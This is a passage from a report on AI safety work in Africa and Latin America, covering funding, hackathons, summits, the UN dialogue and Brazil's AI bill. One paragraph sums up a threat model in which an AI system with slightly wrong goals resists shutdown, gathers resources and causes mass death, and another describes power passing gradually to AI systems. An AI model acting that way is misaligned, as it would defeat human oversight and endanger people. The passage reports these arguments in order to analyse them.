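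AI could help authoritarian governments last longer, because AI agents could follow dissidents around the clock and would be less likely than human police to refuse an order or overthrow the ruler. Abungu and colleagues think Global South countries are especially vulnerable because many have recent histories of dictatorship, weak courts and underfunded civil society groups. They note that only four countries in Latin America were free of dictatorship in 1977.

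They also fear manipulation, because people in poorer countries tend to trust technology more and have had less schooling. This is the weakest of the six arguments, since the link between schooling and manipulation is an inference from studies of misinformation, and the literacy figure for sub-Saharan Africa comes from the website of a safari company's foundation. The cultural argument is better, because developers train models mostly on Western text and then refine them with human judgements or written principles that carry the biases of the people who supply them. Abungu and colleagues doubt that adding local data afterwards would change much.

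Only the last reason is about AI escaping control. Developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want a system to pursue, and the people who rate its answers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A capable system with slightly wrong goals might resist being switched off, gather resources and eventually cause mass death or human extinction. Abungu and colleagues add that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations in many Global South communities' traditions.

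Abungu and colleagues think national rules would achieve little, because users could get round a ban with a virtual private network and the data centres would often be in other countries. They say governments should therefore try to influence the technology while companies are still developing it. They recommend expert study groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address it directly, and coalitions to press Western governments and companies.

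They do not explain why a company in San Francisco would give way to such a coalition. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already asked what part Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic risk in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). In 2025, ILINA was still asking its fellows what means of influence existed.

Five of the six reasons describe larger versions of things that are happening now, so someone who cares only about police surveillance in Harare has a reason to follow what the leading companies are building. But the same observation can support the other side. If weak courts and poor data protection make future AI dangerous in these countries, strengthening both now would help whether or not highly capable AI arrives when expected. Abungu and colleagues would presumably welcome that, but they doubt such measures would be enough.

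### Gradual disempowerment and economic dependency

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that humans could slowly lose influence, a risk that cooperative AI researchers also study. They begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

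If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, the need for people to do it disappears. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not. Workers earn less, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

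Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent either, and the paper says nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process.

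The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American safety work for the EA Forum in 2026 connected this to an older argument in the region. From the middle of the 20th century, Latin American economists argued that countries which sold raw materials and bought manufactured goods would keep falling behind, while foreign companies and governments made the decisions that shaped their economies. In the researcher's view, fear of superintelligence and fear for national sovereignty can be the same worry at different time horizons. African writers make similar points. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to worsen the terms on which poorer countries trade, and Segun and colleagues warn against dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies.

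In both worries, people lose influence when those with power stop needing them. The worries differ over who ends up with the power. In a dependent economy, people abroad benefit. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, Americans and Chinese eventually lose influence too, and much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves.

Dependency and gradual disempowerment therefore need different remedies. A country can try to escape dependency by building its own industry, which is part of the thinking behind LatamGPT, the open model coordinated from Chile. That would do little against gradual disempowerment, because Chilean firms using a Chilean model would face the same pressure to replace their staff. Governments racing to build sovereign AI might even speed up disempowerment. Some poor countries have also caught up, as South Korea did, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could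 be effectively irreversible.

Latin American and African experience is still useful for testing the theory. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they illustrate this with American figures. Many Angolans or Venezuelans would disagree. Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues predict much the same for states that live on AI profits. Their forecast is open to doubt, though, because unlike the argument about dependency, it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all make this assumption.

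### Join, build or adapt

The map's three approaches to safety work were joining foreign institutions, building separate capacity and adapting foreign methods. The argument for building separate capacity is that people cannot shape what they do not have.

The map's author favours adapting and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists used the word in the 1920s for art that devoured European influences to make something new, rather than copying or rejecting them. MiJaBench is the map's best example, because the team in Goiás took a standard method from the big laboratories, rebuilt it around Portuguese and Brazil's minorities, and produced results of interest to developers anywhere.

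Two readers of the map were less hopeful. One, a Brazilian, felt overwhelmed by the national debate. The other, who had looked at careers for young Chileans, thought that the case for local projects was usually weak and that most of the best opportunities were abroad.

That is probably right for the few who can get those jobs, if the aim is to influence frontier models, but it is less helpful to everyone else. Programmes such as MATS reject most applicants, so for most young Chileans the realistic alternative to a local project is to leave the field. The choice also depends on which harms come first. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger should want to be near the companies building the models, but anyone trying to find out why a welfare system in Recife cuts off the wrong families needs to talk to those families and would learn very little about it in Berkeley.

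### What the groups teach and pay for

The organisers in Nairobi, Cape Town and Buenos Aires have rarely taken a formal position on which harms should come first, but their courses and stipends show which ones they prioritise.

| Group | What newcomers study | What it funds or organises |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Nairobi | Seminars on AI governance or technical safety | Projects on African AI policy, liability, misuse and harms from frontier AI |
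| AI Safety South Africa, Cape Town | Courses on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, reading groups | Tests of autonomous agents, research on cooperative AI |
| African Hub, University of Cape Town | Planned degree courses on African AI safety, peace and security | Research on disinformation and harms to women and girls |
| BAISH and AISAR, Buenos Aires | BlueDot courses, workshops that reproduce safety papers | Research on interpretability, evaluations and human oversight |

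ILINA puts catastrophic risk first but asks how it would arise in countries like Kenya, and so teaches people that the two sets of harms are connected. The paper by Abungu and colleagues came out of this approach. Two of Abungu's co-authors had worked at ILINA, Iradukunda as a research fellow and Raqda Sayidali as a researcher while still an undergraduate.

Cape Town has separately funded organisations on each side of the dispute. AI Safety South Africa works mainly on model risk, and the African Hub mainly on deployment risk. The division is less strict than it appears in the table, since members of AI Safety South Africa have also wanted to discuss the Global South.

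Buenos Aires comes closest to focusing only on model risk. BAISH teaches a curriculum from abroad, and its members' papers on debate, reasoning and weapons tests would be as useful in Boston as in Argentina. LANAIS defines safety more broadly but has no research programme to match. A student in Buenos Aires who wanted to study police cameras would probably get more help from one of the digital-rights organisations that were working on surveillance before the hub existed.

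## Who pays, and what small sums have bought

Nearly all the groups' cash comes from abroad, most of it from foundations and charities mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. The donors' interests partly explain what the groups teach. The sums are small by the field's standards, and the spending rules, especially those against paying salaries, have mattered almost as much as the amounts.

### The funders

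The table lists grants whose amounts the donor or recipient has made public. The figures for BAISH and Cape Town come from the recipients.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Condor Camp, two grants, 2023 and 2024 | $953,662 |
| Open Philanthropy | Angela Aristizábal, for a programme at ITAM in Mexico City | $390,155 |
| Open Philanthropy | Cecil Abungu, for a fellowship across English-speaking Africa | $294,000 |
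| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety South Africa, general support | $117,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), 2025 | $77,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | BAISH, from a fund for university organisers | $12,500 |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI Safety South Africa, research on evaluations | $134,000 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cape Town fellowship (pledge) | $100,000 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Cape Town fellowship | $30,000 |
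| BlueDot Impact | BAISH, for courses | $15,000 |
| Kairos | BAISH, for organisers | $6,000 |

These grants total about $2.13 million. Open Philanthropy gave 87% of that, counting grants under both its old and new names. Its true share is lower, because several other donors have not published what they gave.

The 2026 map of Latin American safety work put Open Philanthropy's spending on the region at roughly $800,000, which is too low. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures between them list four grants there, totaling $1,420,817. The map may omit the larger Condor Camp grant, $652,465 from Open Philanthropy in 2024, since the other three total $768,352. Open Philanthropy's grant to Aristizábal is arguably not regional, because it almost certainly paid for the AI Futures Fellowship, which she and a colleague announced, under the names AmAristizabal and Fernandez, for applicants from any country.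 Without that grant, the total is still over $1 million.

About 95% of that $1.42 million went to Condor Camp and the programme at ITAM, both of which have closed. That allocation looks worse now than it did then, since BAISH did not exist in 2023. In Africa, the funder's two known grants total $411,000, less than a third of the $1.42 million, and ILINA and the Cape Town group are both still running.

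BlueDot and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, also depend on Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it recommended $25,649,888 over three years for BlueDot. One year's share is six times the Latin American total, though some of it reaches students in both regions as free courses. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, which reproduces the funder's description, lists $886,285 for Kairos in October 2024.

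The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists it among the funders of the Cape Town fellowship but does not state an amount. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund now also makes matching pledges, which are promises to add money when other donors give, so they help only groups that already have donors.

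Individuals give through Manifund, where some donors are "regrantors", who have a budget to give away as they see fit. An early African appeal there, the Equiano Project's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, raised $2,450 of its $120,000 goal. Two people its founder, Jonas Kgomo, approached said they did not know enough to judge the project. A third, Anton Makiievskyi, liked the idea of training African researchers but suspected that scholarships would do more good than a laboratory. Kgomo answered that grassroots research groups such as Masakhane had worked well in Africa. By his account, the lab went on to run a fellowship and publish papers, with volunteers doing all the research.

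Those replies were honest, and they point to a handicap. A donor in San Francisco can ask three friends about a new project in Berkeley, but may know nobody who has met the organisers of one in Africa. ILINA has had less trouble with this. One supporter of ILINA Program's Manifund appeal described the decision as a bet on its founder, Abungu, whose work they already knew.

Governments pay for part of the work in Cape Town, through the British institute's research grant and through AI4D, a programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the African Hub as the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to concentrate on policy and governance. IDRC does not state the hub's budget. The more than 5 million Canadian dollars mentioned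 in the same announcement is for a separate alliance to study which AI tools work in poorer countries, funded by the two governments, the charity Community Jameel and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org.

### What one place costs

A Cape Town fellow costs about $20,500, an ILINA stipend may rise to $12,000, and BAISH is seeking $3,000 a month for an organiser, but these figures cover quite different things.

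The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship's budget of $20,500 per fellow covers nearly all the costs of three months in Cape Town, but not the mentors' time. The stipend is 46% of the budget, or about $9,400, which is consistent with the $3,000 a month that the UCT AI Initiative advertised. Housing, travel and meals account for 19%, and research managers for 9%. The fiscal sponsor receives 8%, about $1,640, for handling the money. Another 6% is held in reserve, and the remaining 12% goes to overheads, a retreat, computing, office space and memorabilia.

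At that price, the first six fellows needed $123,000. The organisers had $30,000 and a $100,000 pledge from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge depended on their raising another $35,000 first, though they expected the foundation to waive that condition. Ten fellows would have cost $205,000, so the organisers must have raised roughly $75,000 more or spent less on each person.

ILINA hopes to pay a stipend of $12,000, which would match other fellowships on existential risk, and to cover travel to conferences and shared workspaces on top. The fellowship offered $5,000 in 2026. ILINA's appeal was still $79,950 short, an amount that would pay for six stipends and leave just under $8,000 for travel. The proposed stipend is generous compared with the total of about $13,300 that a Cape Town fellow receives in cash, housing, food and flights, particularly for somebody who can live at home.

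BAISH asked for $27,000 to employ one full-time person and a half-time operations lead for six months, or $45,000 to add a full-time person to run its governance work. A full-time organiser would earn $3,000 a month, the same as a Cape Town fellow's stipend. That is a decent salary in Buenos Aires, where an applicant on Manifund who was between jobs in AI safety put the cost of living at $1,500 a month, a third of it rent. But a senior engineer who could work remotely for a foreign company would be giving up higher pay.

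| What the money buys | Cost | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cape Town fellow for three months | $20,500 | Stipend, housing, travel, meals, research managers, computing, fees | Mentors' time |
| An ILINA junior fellow | $12,000 (planned) | Stipend | Travel, seminars, staff |
| A full-time BAISH organiser for six months | $18,000 | Pay | Rooms, events, courses |
| An AISAR scholar for six months | $3,600 | Part-time stipend | Computing, running costs, supervisors' time |
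| An AI Safety East Africa graduate | $0 from outside | – | The founders' money, volunteers' time |

Of these figures, AISAR's understates the cost the most. If the first round of six scholars used up the whole $77,000 grant, AISAR spent about $12,800 per scholar, more than three times the stipend.

AI Safety East Africa got no outside money in 2025, when it produced 22 graduates. It appealed for as little as $500 to keep its communication tools and basic administration going. With $5,000, about a quarter of the cost of one Cape Town fellow, it would also finish the learners' abandoned projects, make small research grants and hold workshops. Memorabilia for ten Cape Town fellows, at 1% of the budget, would come to about $2,000, four times the East African group's minimum request.

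The cost per person, which appears to be zero in East Africa and is $20,500 in Cape Town, is not a fair comparison, because an East African graduate has finished an introductory course while a Cape Town fellow has done three months of research under a specialist. Funders still have real choices to make between some of these budgets. BAISH's larger request is slightly more than the cost of two Cape Town fellows, and would give a community of 250 people its first senior full-time staff. If BAISH can find the right people, that seems the better use of the money.

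### The Global South AI Safety Hackathon

The cheapest activity with good public data is Apart Research's hackathon of 19 to 21 June 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported it. Local organisers ran sites in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report on technical safety, AI security, responsible AI or governance, and they submitted 216 reports.

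Apart awarded six prizes of $1,000 and seven honourable mentions. It allotted the prizes by region: three to Latin America, two to Asia-Pacific and one to Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes, two from the Bogotá site and one working remotely from Cali. Because of the regional allotment, these teams were the best in Latin America but did not necessarily produce half of the best work overall.

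Gelves (2026), who ran the Bogotá site, offers a better comparison in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. He used Apart's scores for all 216 reports to count how many from each city finished in the top fifth. The Mexican attendance and cost figures below come from *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, by the organisers there, Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026).

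| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 | Not published |
| Took part | 33 on the first day | 65, three of them online | Not published |
| Reports | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Winners and honourable mentions | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports in the top 20% | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | About $3,430 | About $2,300 | Not published |
| Cost per participant | $104 | $35 | Not published |

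Gelves has only 14 reports from the two Mexican cities, probably because his list relies on the locations that teams gave themselves.

In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report. Gelves had asked every applicant which problem they would work on and how they would start, preferred people who had already engaged with AI safety, and accepted about 60 for roughly 40 places because he expected many to drop out. Even with this selection, few had done research in the field. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published on AI safety and nine had at most taken a course or read about it.

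Mexico's organisers aimed at beginners. Most participants were students or early-career people from two partner universities. Many arrived expecting to build a product, which the organisers learned in a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough for mentors to turn the teams towards research questions.

The different intakes probably explain much of the difference in results. Mexico spent about a third as much per head as Bogotá, but about $2,300 for each report in the top fifth, compared with about $570 in Bogotá. Bogotá's way of selecting participants is better for an organiser who wants strong papers. The Mexican model is cheaper for introducing students to the subject, but six organisers took three months to prepare it, while Bogotá took six weeks and mostly one person.

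It is less clear whether the local sites themselves improved the work. Four of the six winning teams were outside the 17 cities, although such teams sent only about 40% of the reports. But about 23% of the reports from teams in the cities ranked in the top fifth, compared with 15% of the others. People who travel to a site may be keener to begin with, so these figures don't show whether the sites helped. A site does offer company, food and somebody to ask, which may help beginners finish a report.

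Cape Town had the most reports of any African city, followed by Johannesburg with nine. AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* advertised collaborators and expert feedback in Cape Town, and 500 rand for anyone who referred a friend who finished among the top three in Africa. AI Safety South Africa asked Johannesburg teams to work on the harms most likely to appear where Africans use AI. Neither site has published costs or survey results. The only African winner came from outside the five African cities with a site.

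#### Costs and survey results

Nearly half of Bogotá's $3,430 went on food. The venue, a rented house where people from other cities could sleep, cost $528, and the rest went on furniture, travel, software and advertising. LinkedIn advertisements cost about $180 and brought in one application. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total and AI Safety Colombia paid the rest.

The $104 per participant omits the prizes, the judging and the online platform, which Apart provided for every site. It also omits Gelves's time. If he worked half-time for the six weeks at the salary BAISH proposes, his time was worth about $2,100, which raises the cost to roughly $167 per participant. That is still low compared with Condor Camp's South African week, which cost about $2,500 per place, though that covered seven days with board and lodging.

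Mexico's lower figure depends on free rooms.

Of the 33 people who attended in Bogotá, 16 answered Apart's survey afterwards. All 16 were satisfied, and they rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.3 out of 10 on average. Fourteen were now trying to move into AI safety, and nine were continuing their project or starting a related one. Gelves advises treating the career figure with caution. People who stay to the end of the weekend are more enthusiastic than those who go home on Saturday, and they answered while their enthusiasm was fresh. Even if none of the other 17 changed their plans, 42% of attendees were trying to move into the field, though that could mean anything from reading job advertisements to applying for jobs.

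Gelves also reports what went wrong, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe. The opening talks failed to engage people, and he thinks he may have lost participants as a result. The internet was unreliable and there were no computing credits, so people used their phone data and paid for their own processors. The best technical mentors were available only online, because most Colombians with those skills live abroad. The last day was a national election day.

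Montalvo and colleagues report that Apart selected one team from Mexico for its fellowship, to continue a study of how a middle power could protect its sovereignty over AI. Apart had not yet made its selection from Bogotá by July. Neither organiser has published a later survey, and one done six months after the event would show far more than the first. In *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Electric Sheep and Apart Research had promised only that the best teams in Bengaluru might be invited to the fellowship.

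### Money for events but not for salaries

Gelves could organise only in his spare time, so he used AI agents for some of the work. They built the website, searched for judges and drafted emails to about 50 professors, and the subscriptions and tools cost around $330. Someone still has to meet the professors and supervise the students every week.

Groups funded by small grants are usually short of paid staff time. BAISH says that its funding so far covers day-to-day costs and that its contracts do not allow it to pay salaries. The three funders whose grants it has clearly received gave it $33,500 in total. BAISH also lists $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, the same amount as its smaller request for staff, so this may be the first money it can spend on salaries.

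Donors have reasons for such rules. A grant for a course ends when the course does, whereas an employee will need a salary the next year too. Many small groups have no legal status of their own, so they cannot easily employ anyone. A small grant for books and pizza also limits the loss if the organisers prove unreliable, which matters to a donor who has never met them.

The group can therefore pay for everything except staff time, which it lacks most. Volunteers have trouble keeping up slow work, such as tracking graduates' careers or writing a long application to a large foundation. As a result, the group has little evidence of results and nobody senior to put in charge, and a large foundation wants to see both before it pays for staff. Unpaid work also limits the pool of organisers to people with savings or an understanding employer.

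AI Safety South Africa moved beyond volunteer work with a research grant from the British institute and $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support, which it could spend on its own staff and running costs. It had already completed paid evaluation work that it could show funders. A bounty pays for a result and lets the group decide how to spend the money. Bounties may be the quickest way for a group with a few good engineers to move from volunteer to paid work, but they are of little use to a group that mainly teaches.

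### One donor behind several names

BAISH received $12,500 of the $33,500 directly from Coefficient Giving and the rest from BlueDot and Kairos, which Coefficient Giving finances heavily. If Coefficient Giving decided that student groups were a poor use of money, BAISH could lose all three funders within a year or two.

Groups with a single donor are fragile in less dramatic ways too. They must wait for that donor's deadlines, and if a programme officer misjudges them, no other funder is there to correct the mistake. They can lose an organiser because of a delay of a few months, as happened after FTX collapsed. Coefficient Giving itself depends mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so courses in Buenos Aires could close if the couple changed their minds.

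The Cape Town group relies less on any single donor. Of the $381,000 it listed for itself and its fellowship in 2025, the British institute supplied 35%, Open Philanthropy 31% and the Cooperative AI Foundation 26%. Losing any one of them would hurt the group but probably not close it. The drawback is that each donor wants something different, and two of the three largest sums were for particular research or a particular programme.

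Smaller groups need not wait for a second donor before taking Coefficient Giving's money, since one donor is better than none. Asking for longer grants would be more useful than waiting. BlueDot has a three-year commitment, while AISAR got enough for a six-month scholarship.

### Whose agenda?

Foreign money also raises doubts about whose views the groups represent. The Latin American map, which supports more safety work in the region, describes local institutions as reasonably wary of programmes funded by American donors close to effective altruism, because they don't want to appear to serve someone else's agenda. Their reluctance leaves the groups without a local base and makes them even more dependent on the same donors.

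Open Philanthropy describes all its grants to programmes in the two regions as part of its work on building capacity to reduce global catastrophic risks. An official in Nairobi advised by a group it funds can reasonably ask whether the group would have reached the same conclusions with a different funder.

Defenders can reply that almost nobody local is offering to pay. According to the map, the national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico support AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. In practice, the alternative is for founders to spend their own savings, as in East Africa, and a field of people who can afford to work unpaid would hardly be more representative.

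Other foreign funders are not neutral either. The British and Canadian governments have foreign-policy interests in Africa. Google.org is helping to pay for an alliance that will judge which AI tools work in poorer countries, where Google wants to sell its own. Critics who object to effective altruist donors should also examine the interests of these funders and of the foreign foundations that support many digital-rights groups.

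A stronger reply is that people have used the money to work on topics that nobody in Berkeley is likely to have set. Gelves proposed a hackathon track on autonomous weapons, and Apart accepted it. One of the Bogotá winners then built an open dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. Another Bogotá team, which received an honourable mention, tested AI models for bias in cases from transitional justice, the legal process that deals with crimes committed in an armed conflict.

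The Cape Town fellowship gave its donors more control. Its fellows worked on subjects that matched the Cooperative AI Foundation's research aims, with a "wildcard" track for other subjects if a funder chose to pay for it. This arrangement is normal for research funding, and the foundation is open about it, but it leaves the choice of problem mostly with the funder. Concern about funders setting the agenda is therefore more justified here than in Bogotá.

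Local contributions, whether in cash or in kind, would answer the doubts better than any argument. The universities of Buenos Aires and Cape Town already lend supervisors or their name, and the state of Jalisco lent the hackathon a room. A room costs a government very little, but lending one shows that officials at least accept being associated with the event.

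## The New Delhi summit, the UN dialogue and national laws, 2026

ILINA and AI Safety South Africa held a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits had shifted their focus from the existential risks of frontier systems, the subject at Bletchley Park, to the real-world impact of AI. Concern about those risks had brought such groups into the field. Later in the year, the United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance, and Brazil's lower house repeatedly postponed a vote on an AI bill.

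### The African roundtable

The hour-long session took place on the evening of 20 February, and Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) provides a transcript. Michelle Malonza, who had written with Abungu on how Global South countries might influence AI governance, was one of the moderators. Three of the four panellists had links with the hosts:

- Jonathan Shock's AI initiative at the University of Cape Town was a partner in the Cape Town fellowship.
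- Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the UN's technology office, had co-written the proposal for an African task force with Wiaterek and Abungu.
- Mark Gaffley works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the African Hub with Shock's university.

The fourth, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, was the only one who spoke for a government. He objected to AI systems that make Africans dependent, or that take African data while the profits go elsewhere. He also wanted Africa to redefine existential risk as harm to democracy and social harmony. He thought it was important for a few scientists to study models that go rogue, but he put the chance of a disaster from such models at almost zero and laughed off the idea of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa.

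No African country has nuclear weapons, so the example was easy to dismiss. Thigo did not address the risk that a catastrophe elsewhere could still reach Nairobi, as Abungu and his co-authors had argued since 2024. His answer matters because ILINA had asked its fellows the year before how to make governments more concerned about existential risks. He was about as receptive an official as ILINA was likely to find, because he represents the only African government in the network of safety institutes.

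Shock was more willing to take both concerns seriously, as he had been at the African Hub's launch. His main short-term worry was disinformation around elections in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, much of it aimed at female politicians. He added that one person could now build an AI agent to run a disinformation campaign. This harm is already present and grows worse as models become more capable, so the two sides of the dispute could work on it together.

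Okolo complained about the lack of evidence on AI harms in Africa. When she searches AI incident databases for "Africa", she gets results about African Americans. She mentioned students in Nigeria and South Africa who had trouble contesting marks that an automated system had given them, a story that got little attention outside those countries. Governments cannot easily regulate harms that nobody has recorded. Gaffley described a South African survey in which nearly 75% of respondents knew very little about AI, which suggests that many people could not report an AI harm they suffered.

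Thigo said that African countries had AI strategies but no policies, and that many of his colleagues in government thought AI meant ChatGPT. He told governments to stop competing over who could build the best data centres. He also asked for African scientists to have access to the leading models so they could evaluate them. Researchers already test these models through the public versions, as the African-language benchmarks show, so special access would matter mostly for tests before release and for studying a model's internal workings. Shock announced an African Compute Initiative at his university to share processors with researchers across the continent, which would ease a shortage that has held back nearly every African evaluation project.

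There is no record of a similar session by a Latin American field-building group in New Delhi.

### What the companies promised

In Seoul, ministers had said that test methods should take account of linguistic diversity. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Indian firms and the leading global developers endorsed a commitment in New Delhi to strengthen the testing of AI systems in languages and settings that developers have neglected, with an emphasis on the Global South. They also endorsed a commitment to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills.

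Neither commitment is legally binding. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing commitment as clear but nonbinding, but still a massive step forward. A company that tested its models in Hindi and Spanish and then stopped would risk criticism but no penalty, and a user in Malawi would have nobody to complain to.

The gap the companies promised to narrow is wide. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, so at least some of the industry now treats language coverage as part of preventing catastrophe. That gives African and Latin American testers a stronger argument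 for the companies' attention than fairness alone.

The promise on usage data could also be useful. Thigo told the roundtable that Kenyans were the biggest users of ChatGPT and turned to it mainly for emotional advice, but he gave no source. If companies broke their figures down by country, Kenyan officials could check his claims and decide which tests mattered most.

Thigo also suggested a more binding measure, in which governments would write safety benchmarks and audits into their purchasing contracts. He thought companies responded more to market pressure than to regulation. A supplier that failed an audit would be in breach of contract. But somebody in the ministry would have to understand the audit, and by his own account few people there could.

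### The first UN dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN members had agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set it up by resolution. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (United Nations, 2026). *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil-society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The dialogue included many more African and Latin American governments than the eleven that had signed at least one of the first three summit texts.

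The safety session dealt with how to make national rules compatible, which left little room to discuss what safety means. Orembo recounts that most governments from the Global South used the session to talk about power and capacity. A South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister argued that because a few countries hold most of the AI infrastructure, most of the evidence about AI's risks comes from those countries too. Okolo's empty database searches are one example.

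The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned of dependence on foreign systems, including some trained on poorer countries' own data. Two coalitions of civil-society groups went further in a joint statement, which CADE summarises in *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. They said AI had consolidated neocolonial structures and that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

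At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands said that when AI companies arrive, outsiders get the jobs because local people lack the training. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reports that participants wanted monitoring, policy dialogue, training and a collective regional voice. When it launched a year earlier, LANAIS, the Latin American safety network, had promised to strengthen that voice, but there is no sign that it took part in the event.

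The African Observatory on Responsible AI, part of the Global Center on AI Governance, sent the most detailed African submission on record. It consulted academics, officials, journalists and a Meta employee, as well as Okolo. Its requests included:

- a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights, with red lines that nobody may cross
- a fund for computing power in the Global South, particularly in fragile states
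- separate assessments of the evidence for each region, led by the UN's scientific panel
- travel money, and meetings in places that Africans can easily reach.

The Observatory also wrote that African initiatives start from nothing, grow, run out of funds and collapse, and then somebody else repeats the cycle. Condor Camp followed a similar course. To break the cycle, the Observatory wanted a permanent body, perhaps within Smart Africa or the African Union's development agency.

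The co-chairs' summary called for countries to gain the capacity to develop and govern AI, as well as access to it, and for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Almost every developing country could support these goals, partly because the summary does not oblige anyone to pay for them.

### The scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report at the dialogue. Okolo had read nearly every application to join the panel. She told the New Delhi roundtable that she believed the panel had eight African members, more than the four or five she had expected, but added that inclusion does not always lead to change.

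According to Orembo, the panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of structural vulnerabilities, limited local infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. It also warned that AI systems are least predictable in the low-resource settings where much of the Global South lives. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reports a more general warning that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growth.

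The finding about unpredictability is easier to check, and it fits the African-language tests, in which models often lost track of the question. The claim that poorer countries bear a disproportionate share of the harm is plausible but harder to measure while incident databases contain so little from Africa. The regional assessments the Observatory requested would be a good use of the panel's time.

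The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and Geneva will host the next AI summit the same year. Orembo expects the UN secretariat to rely in the meantime on background work by outside groups, which would give an advantage to organisations that already have written material. She wants Africans to use that time to get their languages into international benchmarks. Many of the groups that the Observatory hoped to include will struggle to attend in New York because flights and American visas are expensive or hard to get.

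### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved PL 2338, a general law on AI, on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments. The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, with different duties for each level (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it remains.

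The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee on the AI bill in April 2025, and that May Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur, the deputy who drafts its opinion. In June 2026 Motta postponed the vote, saying that the text was still in preparation and needed an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an automated article based on the Chamber's records. There is no sign that the Chamber voted on the bill in the following month.

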